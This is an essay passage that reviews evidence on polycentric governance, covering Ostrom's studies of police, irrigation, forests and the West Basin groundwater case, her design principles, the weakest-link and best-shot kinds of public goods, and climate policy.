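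McGinnis's advice to reformers adds to the suspicion. Economists often blame a market's failure on a "missing market", and he suggests looking for "missing institutions" in the same way. This is sensible advice for somebody repairing a health system, who needs to know what to add, but it doesn't support the theory, because after almost any failure one can think of an institution that would have prevented it.

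The Bloomington school, the Ostroms' colleagues and successors, has a reasonable reply. Vincent Ostrom denied that all polycentric systems are efficient, and he wanted researchers to look for cases where rival theories predict opposite results, so that one could be shown to be wrong. Blomquist and Schröder place arrangements with many bodies on a spectrum from polycentric to an uncoordinated "mess". They say that duplication and overlap may help or harm, depending on the situation and on what the observer values. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues report both good and bad outcomes in the published case studies of polycentric governance, and conclude that it is no panacea.

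The school accepts that polycentric systems can fail, but saying that the outcome depends on the situation doesn't predict when they will. Part of the problem is that writers use "polycentricity" in several senses. Thiel (2017), in *The Scope of Polycentric Governance Analysis and Resulting Challenges*, distinguishes polycentricity as a description of how a society is organised from the theory that such organisation is desirable and from the theory that explains its effects. Showing that a country has many centres of decision supports only the description.

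Lubell complains that polycentric governance largely lacks an explanatory theory. Most policy areas in democracies already have many decision-making centres, so if all of them count as polycentric, there is nothing left to compare them with. Elinor Ostrom warned that polycentric systems are no cure-all, but in Lubell's view neither she nor her successors worked out how much polycentricity, or what type, is useful in different circumstances.

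Lubell's own research concerns decisions in one forum that make matters worse in another. Suppose a river board limits how much water farmers may pump, and the farmers turn to wells that a groundwater board is trying to protect. The conflict could mean that there are too many boards. It could also be an acceptable drawback of having a board that deals with a new problem. It could even be useful, if the second board stops the members of the first from deciding everything in their own favour. Lubell says that choosing between these interpretations requires a better theory, tested on many systems. He admits that he is promoting his own framework as the beginning of such a theory, but the gap he describes is real. The definition of polycentric governance does not specify how many bodies should deal with a given danger.

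Narrower claims can be proven false, provided that researchers apply the three tests before they look at the results. For example, the reformers of the 1960s expected one large police department to serve a city better than several small ones, while the Ostroms expected that it often would not. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested these expectations by comparing police departments.

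## What studies of police, water and forests found

### Police departments in similar neighbourhoods

Big cities have more crime than most suburbs, so simply comparing crime rates would make almost any large police department look bad. In 1970 Elinor Ostrom and her students avoided this problem by comparing three Indianapolis suburbs that had their own small departments with adjacent neighbourhoods that had similar residents but were patrolled by the city's much larger department. They asked residents of both areas whether they had been victims of crime, how quickly officers came and how they rated the police. Ostrom's group repeated the study in Chicago and St Louis, and other researchers did so in Grand Rapids and Nashville.

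Ostrom reports that no large centralised department in these cities outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods across the range of indicators. She and her colleagues then studied 80 metropolitan areas. They rarely found two departments providing the same service to the same residents, which was the waste that reformers complained of. Areas with many independent patrol forces got more police work out of the same resources. But areas where only a few bodies supplied radio communications and crime laboratories were more efficient in those services, so the reformers were partly right. This fits the 1961 argument that different services suit different sizes of organisation.

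Measures of efficiency miss much of what matters in policing. In 2015 the US Department of Justice found that the police in Ferguson, a small suburb of St Louis, had concentrated on raising money for the city through fines, at the expense of its Black residents in particular. A small department is close to its residents, but also to a town hall that may be short of money. Residents can also see for themselves how good patrols are, as they can with rubbish collection.

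### Canals in the hands of farmers and officials

Irrigation allows a comparison between users who make their own rules and government agencies that make rules for them. Shui Yan Tang, one of Ostrom's colleagues, coded 47 case studies of irrigation systems from many countries. Ostrom's Nobel article reports 18 successes among the 25 systems that farmers managed. It gives a success rate of "40 percent (n = 7)" for the 12 systems that government agencies managed, which cannot be right, because 7 out of 12 is 58 per cent.

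*The Governance and Management of Irrigation Systems*, by Tang and Ostrom, reprints a table from Tang's 1992 book that covers 14 agency irrigation systems. Six of them, or 43 per cent, were successful, meaning that users mostly kept the rules and the canals were in adequate repair. Tang also separated the agencies that governed everything from those that shared the work with farmers' own organisations.

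| Who governed the system | Systems | Did well |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 25 | 18 |
| A government agency, with farmers' own organisations on the local channels | 8 | 6 |
| A government agency alone | 6 | 0 |

If farmers' organisations made no difference, there would be only about a one in a hundred chance of all six successes falling among those eight systems. The numbers are small, but they don't support a simple contrast between farmers and the state. Systems where an agency ran the main works and farmers made rules for the local channels did about as well as those that farmers ran by themselves. This arrangement is a form of nested governance, and it depends on the agency to run the main works.

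Local rules helped because fields differ. At Gondalpur in Pakistan, the official rota for taking water didn't account for the soil, so farmers worked out an unofficial one that gave extra time to sandy or high fields, which take longer to irrigate. The engineer in charge was responsible for thousands of hectares and took his instructions from headquarters, whose budget depended on the length and capacity of its canals rather than on the harvest. But having two levels of management doesn't help if they aren't coordinated. At Dhabi Minor, water entered the local channel on one schedule and farmers took turns on another, so a farmer's turn could come when the channel was dry.

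Governments may take on the difficult rivers and leave the easy streams to villagers, which could make farmer management look better than it is. In Nepal, Ostrom's colleagues tried to allow for this by adding large farmer-run systems and small government ones to their sample, to separate the effect of size from the effect of management. Wai Fung Lam then compared the condition of the canals, the water reaching farmers at the far end and the size of the harvest, controlling for differences in the surroundings. Farmer-run systems did better on all three, and a later database of 229 systems confirmed the result. This is good evidence about Nepalese canals, but statistical controls can't fully make up for the lack of random assignment.

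Governments concluded that they should hand canals over to their users, but this has gone less well. Solving for Pattern's *Challenges in irrigation system governance* (2013) describes a review by Aditi Mukherji and colleagues of 108 attempts in 20 Asian countries to transfer large public systems to water users' associations or involve users in running them. The International Water Management Institute (IWMI) reports that success depended on local conditions that are costly and perhaps impossible to reproduce elsewhere, and it blames the model rather than poor execution.

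Tang and Ostrom had already described how a transfer can do harm. Farmers at Tanrwan, in the Indian state of Bihar, repaired their channels twice a year and patrolled them against theft. In 1978 an official agency set up a formal society with model bylaws and made the farmers adopt a rota that did not suit their land. Officials then failed to release the water on time, and the farmers ended up cooperating less than before. A central body cannot create a working decision-making centre by registering one, and it can damage one that already exists.

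### Forests and the people who watch them

Tanya Hayes studied 163 forests to test the view of many conservationists that governments should own forests and declare them protected. She used a research network that Ostrom's colleagues had set up in several countries. Foresters who had measured sample plots rated vegetation density on a five-point scale. The 76 government forests with protected status were statistically no denser than the 87 public, private and communal forests that people used for other purposes.

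Monitoring did matter. Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom studied 178 groups of forest users and found that the more a group monitored its forest, the denser the forest was. This held whether or not the group had a formal organisation, depended heavily on the forest or had strong social ties. Monitoring may not be the whole cause, because people have more reason to guard a forest that is still valuable. But other researchers in the network found the same pattern. Users with the right to harvest were also more likely to watch for illegal cutting themselves.

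Neither government ownership nor village control guarantees that a forest will be protected. A government that lists a forest as a protected area has named an owner, but the trees are no better off unless someone patrols. Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, points out that some governments took over forests and fisheries from local communities and then could not police them, so they became open to all in practice despite having a legal owner. Communities did best where the temptation to cut was weakest. In a study of 152 forests, Ashwini Chhatre and Arun Agrawal found that regrowth was most likely where the forest was small or medium-sized, its timber had little commercial value and people did not live off it.

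### Eight players and a shared pool

Because many things vary at once in the field, Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker built a commons in the laboratory. Eight students each divided tokens between a safe investment and a common pool. A token paid 5 cents in the safe investment and 23 cents in the pool, less a quarter of a cent for every token anyone had put in the pool.

The group does best with 36 tokens in the pool, each earning 14 cents. If a player adds one more, that token earns 13.75 cents, which is 8.75 cents more than it would have earned in the safe investment. But it also lowers the return on each of the other 36 tokens by a quarter of a cent, a total loss of 9 cents, so the group is slightly worse off. The player owns only four or five of those 36 tokens and bears about 1 cent of the loss, which leaves a profit of more than 7 cents. Every player has the same reason to add tokens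 until each has put in 8 and the pool holds 64. The pool then earns the group 128 cents more than the safe investment would, compared with 324 cents more at 36 tokens.

Game theory predicted that players would put in 64 tokens, and those who could not talk put in even more. When players could talk face to face, they agreed on lower amounts and often kept their word, although nobody could enforce a promise and each player saw only the group's total. When players could pay to fine one another but could not talk, they fined so often that the cost cancelled out the gains. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, reaching 90 per cent of the optimum even after the fines.

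A field version in Colombia compared conversation with an outside rule. Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues asked villagers to decide how much time to spend harvesting in an imaginary forest. Players in five villages could talk to each other, while those in five others faced a rule that set harvesting time at the ideal amount, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection and a penalty for breaking it. The villagers under the rule took more than those who talked. The researchers chose the low inspection rate because it was realistic for poor rural areas, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rule would have worked with stronger enforcement.

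These experiments show that people who share a resource can avoid ruining it without somebody outside stopping them. However, the experimenters told all the players how the pool worked and announced the total after every round. People facing a slow threat usually lack this information.

### The West Basin

Pumpers in the West Basin, a body of groundwater under the coast south-west of Los Angeles, could not see the water they shared. Blomquist and Ostrom (1985), in *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma*, quote a local account of 250,000 people in 82,000 homes who relied on a supply "believed to be abundant and constant". Cities, water companies and oil refineries took out more water each year than flowed back in. The water level fell below sea level, and salt water moved inland through the sand and gravel.

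Salt spoiled the wells nearest the coast first. A single salty well proved little about the basin, since a cracked pipe can also make a well salty, and owners further inland still had good water. Erik Nordman explains that a town that cut its pumping alone would only have left more water for its neighbours. The increasing salt still drove some pumpers to act, according to Ostrom's 1965 dissertation, *Public Entrepreneurship*. In the 1940s, engineers from the US Geological Survey and Los Angeles County studied the rocks and the advancing salt, which provided evidence about the whole basin where there had been only complaints about particular wells.

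In 1945 two water companies and the city of Torrance sued the other pumpers and asked a court to settle how much each could take. The next year the pumpers formed an association, where they met regularly while their lawyers opposed each other in court. The court appointed the state's Division of Water Resources as referee, to find out how much each party had pumped and how much the basin could supply. Its 1952 report came as a shock, because the pumpers were taking about 90,000 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is roughly 1,200 cubic metres) and the referee thought the basin could safely supply about 30,000.

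Californian law was so unclear that nobody could predict who would win in court. Landowners above the basin had one kind of right, cities that piped water elsewhere had another, and a long period of overpumping could turn one into the other. A pumper who went to trial might keep everything or lose nearly all of it. Users of the nearby Raymond Basin had already dealt with this problem by all giving up the same proportion of their water, and the California Supreme Court had upheld the arrangement in 1949. Most of the large West Basin pumpers signed a similar interim agreement in 1955. The trial court made the limits permanent in 1961, and the city of Hawthorne, which had refused to sign, lost its appeal.

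The agreed limits came to about 64,000 acre-feet, more than twice what the referee thought safe, so the pumpers still had to find more water. Voters had created a district in 1947 to buy water from outside. The county's flood control agency drilled a line of wells along the coast and pumped fresh water into them to hold back the sea. Voluntary contributions to refill the basin would have failed because pumpers could benefit without contributing. The pumpers persuaded the state legislature to pass a law in 1955 that allowed a new kind of district to charge everyone for each acre-foot pumped, and voters set one up in 1959. The district's history, published by WRD, quotes Ostrom's description of pumpers who organised voluntarily, although the charge was compulsory.

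The arrangement has lasted. West Basin Municipal Water District's *Groundwater & Seawater Barriers* reports current pumping of about 52,000 acre-feet a year, a fifth of what the area's customers use. A watermaster, an official who checks pumping for the court, publishes each party's use alongside its rights. The West Coast Basin Watermaster (2025) reports every year on water levels and the seawater barriers, and the court can still change its judgment.

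No single body owned the threat. State engineers measured it, the pumpers and a judge limited the damage, the county held back the seawater, and a special district raised the money. Each knew what the others were doing and acted on it, under laws that bound them all. This is about as good an example as the literature offers of many centres managing a slow, hidden danger together. But salt had already ruined coastal wells by the time they acted, and salty water remains trapped on the landward side of the barrier. The pumpers took 16 years to get from the first lawsuit to a final judgment, a delay that was tolerable because groundwater moves slowly.

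### The design principles

Ostrom first hoped to find particular rules that made a commons last. She found too many. The case studies contained 27 different rules about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could take, and none of them worked everywhere. She then looked for more general features that long-lived arrangements shared and failed ones lacked. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, called them design principles. In the wording that she later took over from Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomas, they are roughly these:

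1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people affected can help to change the rules.
4. Monitors who are users, or answer to them, check both the resource and how much people take.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
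7. The government recognises the users' right to make rules.
8. Where the resource is part of something larger, governance has several nested layers.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomas checked the principles against other researchers' findings. Ostrom cites a 2009 version of their review, which covered more than 100 studies. Two-thirds of these confirmed that robust systems had most of the principles and failed ones did not. Their 2010 article narrowed the set to 91 studies and again found good support. Some of the dissenting researchers had read the principles very strictly and thought successful communities were more flexible.

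A list that requires only "most" of eight features is easy to satisfy and gives no guidance on which ones a community can do without. In 2016, Jacopo Baggio and colleagues looked for combinations of principles in 69 cases. Clear rules about membership mattered most for resources that move around, such as fish, while monitoring mattered more for forests and irrigation water. Rules that fitted local conditions and kept members' contributions in proportion to their benefits were associated with success for every type of resource. Chai and Schoon (2016), in *Institutions and government efficiency*, likewise found that efficient irrigation districts in China used several different combinations of institutions. The principles are therefore more useful for assessing an existing arrangement than for designing a new one.

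The first principle also limits where the list applies. Geologists could map the edge of the West Basin, and the court could name everyone with a well. The supermarket chain, the benefits agency and the army that each hand decisions to AI systems have no such boundary, and most would not think of themselves as users of the same thing.

### Four objections

The most obvious worry is how the cases were chosen. Ostrom's team went through more than 500 case studies and kept the 91 that had the necessary information, covering 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of inshore fishers. Researchers tend to write about communities whose shared resource still exists, so a village that ruined its fishery in 1900 is unlikely to be included. None of the 44 fishing groups had a government manager, so the fishing cases can't be used to compare local management with central control. Ostrom did include failures.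 A quarter of the fishing groups had no organisation at all, and her 1990 book has a chapter on arrangements that broke down or looked fragile, including other groundwater basins in California.

Pumpers in the Mojave Desert had the same courts and state laws as those in the West Basin, but they abandoned their lawsuit in the 1970s and did not get a judgment until the 1990s. By 2014 courts had settled pumping rights in only about two dozen of the state's more than 500 basins, and many of the others were losing water. That year the legislature ordered local agencies in the most important basins to bring pumping under control within about twenty years. It allowed the state to step in where they failed, without putting it in charge of every well. Users can still go to court. According to Downey Brand's *Second District Court of Appeal Affirms Judgment* (2026), an appeal court on 5 March 2026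 upheld the first full settlement of a basin's rights since the law passed, in the Las Posas Valley.

Eduardo Araral argued in 2014 that Ostrom had refuted Hardin only for small, local commons, and that Hardin was still right about national and global ones. The West Basin is a partial answer, since it served a quarter of a million people. But the type of resource matters as well as its size. In *All CPRs Are Not Created Equal*, Blomquist, Schlager and Tang (1991) criticize economists for prescribing the same "unified directing power" for every commons. They distinguish resources by whether the thing people take stays put and whether it can be stored. Groundwater does both, so a pumper who leaves water in the ground can expect to find it there next year, whereas a fish that one fisherman spares will probably be caught by another. The West Basin was therefore physically one of the easier cases,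 however hard its politics were.

A third difficulty is that much of this evidence concerns single communities that govern themselves, rather than polycentric governance. The comparison in Nepal is mostly between two kinds of single manager, and it favours the local one. The evidence that meets the three tests of independence, mutual adjustment and shared rules comes from the police studies, the irrigation systems that agencies shared with farmers, and the West Basin. This is much less evidence than the literature on the commons suggests. It also favours local bodies, which did well when a larger body handled what they could not.

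The larger body was usually the state. In 2014 the political scientist Jane Mansbridge examined Ostrom's cases and found that governments do four things for local users. They threaten to impose a solution if the users cannot agree, provide fairly neutral information, offer a place to negotiate, and help to monitor the agreement and punish those who break it. All four were present in the West Basin. The judge could have ordered pumping cut by two-thirds, state engineers supplied the referee's figures, the court gave the parties a reason and a place to bargain, and its watermaster still checks the pumping.

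Ostrom never denied this. Her seventh and eighth principles refer to governments and larger units, and the theory had allowed for central bodies since 1961, so readers who take her work as proof that communities can manage without the state have misread it. The West Basin doesn't support the case for a single owner either, because the pumpers worked out the solution themselves and the state never ran the basin. They did need the power to compel a minority, and they got it from a court and a legislature that already had authority over all of them.

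### Comparing whole regimes

Few researchers have compared polycentric arrangements directly with fragmented and centralised ones. In 2014, Claudia Pahl-Wostl and Christian Knieper did so for more than two dozen river basins around the world to see which kinds of water governance coped best with climate change. They sorted the basins by how widely power was spread and how well the different bodies coordinated. Regimes where power was spread out were classed as polycentric if coordination was good and fragmented if it was poor. They found that polycentric regimes were better able to adapt.

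The result supports the theory less than it appears to, because the two researchers' definition of polycentric already includes good coordination. The contrast with fragmented basins is more useful, since it suggests that spreading power among unconnected bodies does not help. A snapshot of existing basins cannot show whether a reform that creates more centres will lead to polycentric or fragmented governance. Much of the information also came from experts' judgements about basins they knew, and an expert who admires how a river is run may rate both its coordination and its preparations highly.

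The other gap in this research is its short time span. A systematic review by Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues (2023), *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance*, found that most studies cover two years or less and only a handful cover longer periods. A danger that builds over decades needs studies that cover about as long. A researcher who had looked at the West Basin only in 1953 would have seen a lawsuit, a shocking report and rising salt levels, and might well have classified its governance as fragmented.

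Among the failures, Baldwin and colleagues cite Evan Lieberman's 2011 study of how South Africa dealt with HIV. The epidemic was slow and called for a public good, so it is a closer match than a canal to the threats at issue here. But the national government, the body with the most authority, was badly wrong. President Thabo Mbeki questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his government held back the drugs that stop mothers from passing the virus to their babies. The Western Cape province supplied them anyway. A campaign group sued, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to provide the drugs in public hospitals nationwide.

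## Global threats and the kind of joint effort they require

Countries that face a global threat have to act together without an authority above them. South Africa's Constitutional Court could order the government to supply a drug, and a Californian judge could limit how much water a city pumped, but no court can order China or the United States to burn less coal. The harm that one uncooperative country can do depends on how the countries' contributions combine.

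### Four ways of combining contributions

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. In a weakest-link effort, the smallest contribution determines the result. If each family on a low-lying island maintains one stretch of the sea wall, the height of the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. In a best-shot effort, the largest contribution determines the result, as when several batteries fire at an incoming missile and one hit is enough. Later writers added the threshold effort, which achieves nothing until contributions reach a certain level.

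Suppose ten parties can each supply 10 units, and one of them supplies none.

| Kind of effort | What sets the result | Example | Result with one party missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | The total | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 90 units out of 100 |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Eradicating a disease | Nothing |
| Best shot | The largest contribution | Diverting an asteroid | Complete |
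| Threshold | Whether the total reaches a certain level | Vaccinating enough people to stop an outbreak | Complete if the level is 90 or lower, nothing if it is higher |

Weakest-link efforts give parties the least reason to free-ride, even though they look the most fragile. Suppose ten parties can each supply 10 units at a cost of 10, and the complete result is worth 20 to each of them. If the contributions are added together and the other nine parties contribute, a party that holds back saves 10 and loses only a tenth of the benefit, or 2. In a weakest-link effort, it saves 10 and loses the whole 20. In a best-shot effort, it saves 10 and loses nothing as long as another party acts. Hirshleifer therefore expected undersupply to be milder than usual in weakest-link efforts and worse in best-shot ones. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models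 of Public Goods*, found this pattern among players who contributed in turn.

A weakest-link effort can fail without any free-riding. A party may not want the result, or may be too poor or badly governed to do its part. It may also hold back because it doubts the others, since its own spending is wasted if any one of them fails.

### Smallpox, polio and the ozone layer

The economist Scott Barrett applied these distinctions to countries in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*. The book has separate chapters on single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts, his term for sums. In a review also titled *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) mentions an asteroid-diversion system and a satellite positioning system as best efforts. One rich country may gain enough from either to pay for it alone, though it would still prefer another country to pay.

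A disease can be eradicated only if every country eliminates it. The World Health Organization coordinated the campaign against smallpox but could not compel any government to take part. Some of the countries where smallpox remained could not afford to eliminate it, so others helped pay. According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, donors provided $98 million and the affected countries $200 million. The United States, the largest donor, now recovers its contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate people or treat the disease. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

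Polio has proved harder to eradicate. In 2003 the Nigerian state of Kano suspended vaccination because of rumours that the vaccine caused infertility. The virus spread from northern Nigeria to about twenty countries, many of which had already eliminated it. Kano's leaders used the independence that advocates of polycentric governance value, and their decision harmed people in other countries. In 2025 wild polio was still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan, 37 years after the eradication campaign began.

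Protecting the ozone layer and limiting climate change both depend on countries' combined efforts, so a country as small as Monaco can stay out of either without doing much damage. Yet the treaties addressing these two problems had very different results. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that did not join. Once enough countries had signed, staying out meant losing suppliers and customers, and eventually every UN member joined. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for fewer than forty industrialised countries and left more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing.

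Anomaly adds that governments had an easier choice with ozone. Industry soon had cheap substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals, while replacing coal and oil was expensive. Barrett agrees in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). He classes ozone with smallpox as a comparatively easy problem and says many of the remaining problems will be harder.

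The Montreal Protocol does not fully support either side of the argument about ownership. It worked through one worldwide set of rules, so it is poor evidence for leaving a global problem to local initiative. But no world body enforced those rules. Independent governments applied the trade restrictions, and each had more reason to join as more of the others joined. The arrangement therefore passes all three tests for polycentric governance.

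### Ostrom's argument about climate change

By 2009 governments had spent well over a decade negotiating over climate change, and the United States had refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, a background paper for the World Bank, Ostrom (2009) argued against relying on a global treaty alone. Her argument has four premises.

Cutting emissions brings benefits at many levels. An insulated house costs less to heat, and a city with fewer cars has cleaner air. Ostrom cites a study of 51 American metropolitan areas, where falling air pollution added about a third of a year to average life expectancy. Berkeley, California, offered to pay for solar panels and let owners repay the money through their property tax over 20 years. Applicants claimed the pilot's $1.5 million within ten minutes.

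Local benefits can remove the incentive to free-ride. If a measure costs 1 and brings 0.2 to each of ten parties, the party that buys it loses 0.8. If it also saves the buyer 0.9 in fuel, the buyer gains 0.1 overall and will act whatever the other nine do. But this works only for measures that nearly pay for themselves. *Climate change* (Paavola, 2011) cites an estimate that about a third of the emission cuts needed by 2030 would save money, which leaves two-thirds that would have a net cost.

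Ostrom's second premise is that people make sacrifices more readily when they trust others to do the same. She thought people could learn what others were doing more easily in small and medium-sized units than in a single worldwide scheme. In Sacramento, a power company told 35,000 customers how their energy use compared with their neighbours', and gave smiley faces to those who used less. The 35,000 cut their use by 2 per cent more than other customers. The programme was inexpensive, but its effect was small. It also relied on people responding to their neighbours, whereas a steelmaker in Ohio needs to know what steelmakers in India are doing. Ostrom proposed linking the small units through shared information and monitoring, which is itself a large undertaking.

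Third, people learn what works from experiments at many levels. London introduced a charge for driving into the city centre in 2003, and Stockholm and Milan introduced their own after watching the results. Large schemes can go wrong too. The Kyoto Protocol allowed rich countries to buy credits from projects that reduced emissions in poorer ones, and factories that made refrigerants earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas. The credits brought in €4.7 billion for work that should have cost about €100 million, and some factories produced more of the gas to be paid for destroying it.

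The last premise is that emissions accumulate while diplomats negotiate a treaty, so even small cuts made in the meantime have some value. This is hard to dispute. It is a reason to start early, but it is little help in judging how much local action can achieve. Ostrom wrote that she did not mean to challenge the need for global policies.

She also conceded several drawbacks:

- **Leakage.** A factory may move to a region with weaker rules and go on polluting. Leakage can also work through prices. If one country protects its forests, timber becomes dearer and loggers elsewhere have more reason to cut.
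- **Inconsistent policies.** A company that develops a cleaner technology can sell it only where it fits the local rules, and that market may be too small to repay the investment.
- **Free-riding.** Many governments and companies were increasing their emissions without any policy to limit them.
- **Poor certification.** In a sample of 93 projects that sold credits, most had been approved by consultants who lacked the necessary knowledge.

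Leakage matters most for the argument because it can cancel a region's emissions cuts. If a region reduces its emissions by 10 units and 4 of them reappear abroad, global emissions fall by only 6, even though the region has paid to cut 10.

### Cole's defence and the critics' reply

Daniel Cole, a legal scholar at Indiana University, thought that Ostrom had never fully explained why many centres should produce a better climate. *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* (Cole, 2015) concentrates on trust. Parties that talk often and keep small promises gain reputations for reliability, which makes their larger promises believable. Thousands of delegates at a United Nations summit have little chance to do this. Cole draws on the laboratory and village experiments in which talking increased cooperation.

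Cole's main example from diplomacy is a working group that China and the United States set up in April 2013. Officials met in private, and in November 2014 the two presidents announced a deal. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and China would halt the growth of its carbon dioxide emissions by about 2030. Cole admitted that these were only pledges and that an American election could reverse them. He also thought trust would probably grow too slowly for the world to avoid substantial adaptation to a hotter climate.

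The deal helped to prepare the Paris Agreement of 2015, so Cole was right that quiet talks between two countries could help the global negotiations. The deal is weaker evidence for involving many centres, because the two governments were the world's largest emitters and their officials could bargain because so few others took part.

Critics doubt that goodwill can overcome the incentives. Barrett (1999) warned that an international system without a central authority may be unable to sustain the outcome that is best for everyone. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out his later model of voluntary treaties, which shows why.

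Suppose each of ten parties can buy a measure that costs 1 and brings 0.2 to every party, with no local savings. If six agree to buy it, each receives 1.2 for its outlay of 1. All six stay in the agreement because if one left, the other five would only break even and have no reason to continue, and the one that left would lose its gain of 0.2. A seventh party won't join, because it receives 1.2 for nothing outside the agreement and would gain only 0.4 after its outlay inside it. The agreement therefore achieves six-tenths of what all ten could achieve.

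Now suppose the measure brings 0.5 to each party. Three members are enough to make an agreement worthwhile, and by the same reasoning the other seven stay out, so the agreement achieves only three-tenths of what is possible. In this model, voluntary treaties do worst where cooperation would bring the most. The model leaves out reputation and penalties, and it assumes that each party either adopts the measure in full or does nothing. The local benefits Ostrom describes and trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol would both improve the outcome.

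*The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* goes further than Ostrom did. It compares polycentric systems with national governments that try to direct climate policy from the centre, and credits polycentric systems with six advantages, including competition, legitimacy and resilience. These advantages are reasons to expect better results, but checking whether those results followed requires looking at emissions.

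### What happened to emissions

Early figures from voluntary schemes show both their achievements and their limits. By 2006 a programme called Cities for Climate Protection included 550 local governments, whose combined emissions were comparable to those of Germany or Japan. Paavola reports that these governments had cut their emissions by 3 per cent since 1990 and saved about $35 for every tonne cut. The organisers supplied these figures, which don't show how much the cities would have cut without the programme. Over the same period, large cement companies in another voluntary scheme reduced their emissions per tonne of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, by 6 per cent. Their total emissions still rose by 35 per cent because they made 50 per cent more cement.

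Of the schemes Ostrom described, one with compulsory limits produced the largest measured cuts in emissions. The European Union's scheme caps the emissions of around 10,000 power stations and factories, lets them trade allowances, and fines those that emit more than their allowances cover. The European Commission reported that by 2024 these emissions had fallen to about half their 2005 level. Cheaper renewable energy and slow industrial growth also contributed to the fall. The scheme is regional, as Ostrom recommended, but it depends on a legislature and courts with authority over every plant.

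Other governments have followed, and in 2025 the World Bank counted 80 carbon taxes and trading schemes, covering about 28 per cent of global emissions. In January 2026 the European Union put a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and several other goods to reduce the leakage that Ostrom worried about. The charge gives exporting countries a reason to tax carbon themselves and keep the revenue. This is mutual adjustment, although the exporting countries may see it as coercion.

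Her premise about learning has held up best. In 1995 the German city of Aachen arranged for owners of solar panels to be paid enough for their electricity to cover their costs. Other towns copied the scheme, and a national law followed in 2000. German demand encouraged Chinese manufacturers to expand, and the price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent in the decade after 2010, without any single body planning it. Because panels are now cheap, many countries build solar power to save money. But national subsidies in Germany and China paid for most of the expansion, so Aachen's experiment mattered largely because bigger governments adopted it.

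Countries have slowed the growth of global emissions but have not reversed it. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, projected that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels would reach a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025, about a fifth more than in 2009. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming this century, down from the 3–3.5°C projected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

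China and the United States, the two parties to Cole's favourite deal, have made unequal progress on their pledges. China's emissions were roughly flat in 2024 and 2025, which puts its pledge within reach. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated that American emissions in 2025 were about 18 per cent below their 2005 level, well short of the promised 26–28 per cent. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Many American states and cities kept their own targets, which limits the damage but doesn't replace federal policy.

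None of this is a clean test, because nobody can observe a world with only a treaty or only local action. Still, the record counts against confident claims that local efforts achieve nothing without a binding global agreement, or that enough of them will add up to a solution.

### Local and global penalties

A model can compare arrangements that haven't occurred separately in history. In 2013 Vítor Vasconcelos, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco used one to test whether local or global institutions are better at getting people to contribute. Players belong to small groups, and each can contribute part of their money to a shared target. If too few contribute, everyone in the group may lose whatever they have left. The researchers varied the probability of this loss, which they called the risk. Some players also pay for an institution that fines those who contribute nothing. Over time, players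 tend to copy whoever is doing better.

In one version, each group has its own institution, while in the other, a single institution covers the whole population. Either works only if enough players pay for it. Local institutions led to widespread cooperation, especially when the risk was low and players had little other reason to contribute. A global institution increased cooperation only slightly, if at all.

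Suppose an institution needs support from a quarter of those it covers before it can fine free-riders. In a group of four, one supporter is enough, and other groups can copy the success. In a population of 100, a global institution needs 25 supporters, and the first 24 pay for an institution that can't fine anyone until the 25th joins.

This supports Ostrom's view that small units can get started sooner. However, each group in the model has its own target and suffers its own disaster, so it can save itself while others fail. That fits towns that each maintain their own reservoir, but countries share one atmosphere, and a group of countries that meets its target will still warm if the others miss theirs. The model also lets an institution fine members who never agreed to it, a power that countries mostly lack over each other. The model is therefore better evidence about how penalties spread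 than about whether local penalties could stabilise the climate.

### A threshold that nobody can locate

Parts of the climate system may have thresholds, such as a temperature beyond which the Greenland ice sheet is bound to melt. A threshold can help cooperation, since everyone knows that doing slightly too little to avoid crossing it would be a disaster. In 2012 Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment on what happens when people don't know where the threshold is.

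In one experiment, students played in groups of ten, and each had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. A player's first ten tokens cost 10 cents each to contribute, and the other ten cost €1 each. Every contributed token earned each player in the group 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 tokens, each player lost €15. Players could propose a target and announce what they would contribute, but they didn't have to keep their promises.

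If everyone in a group intends to give 15 tokens, a player who withholds one saves €1 and loses €15, so it makes sense to keep the promise. In other groups, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 tokens, with every value equally likely. Withholding one token then raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which costs the player 15 cents on average, plus the 5 cents the token would have earned. The player saves €1 and loses 20 cents. The ten players together lose €2, so withholding the token benefits the player but harms the group. Uncertainty about the threshold turns a threshold effort back into a sum, in which players are tempted to free-ride.

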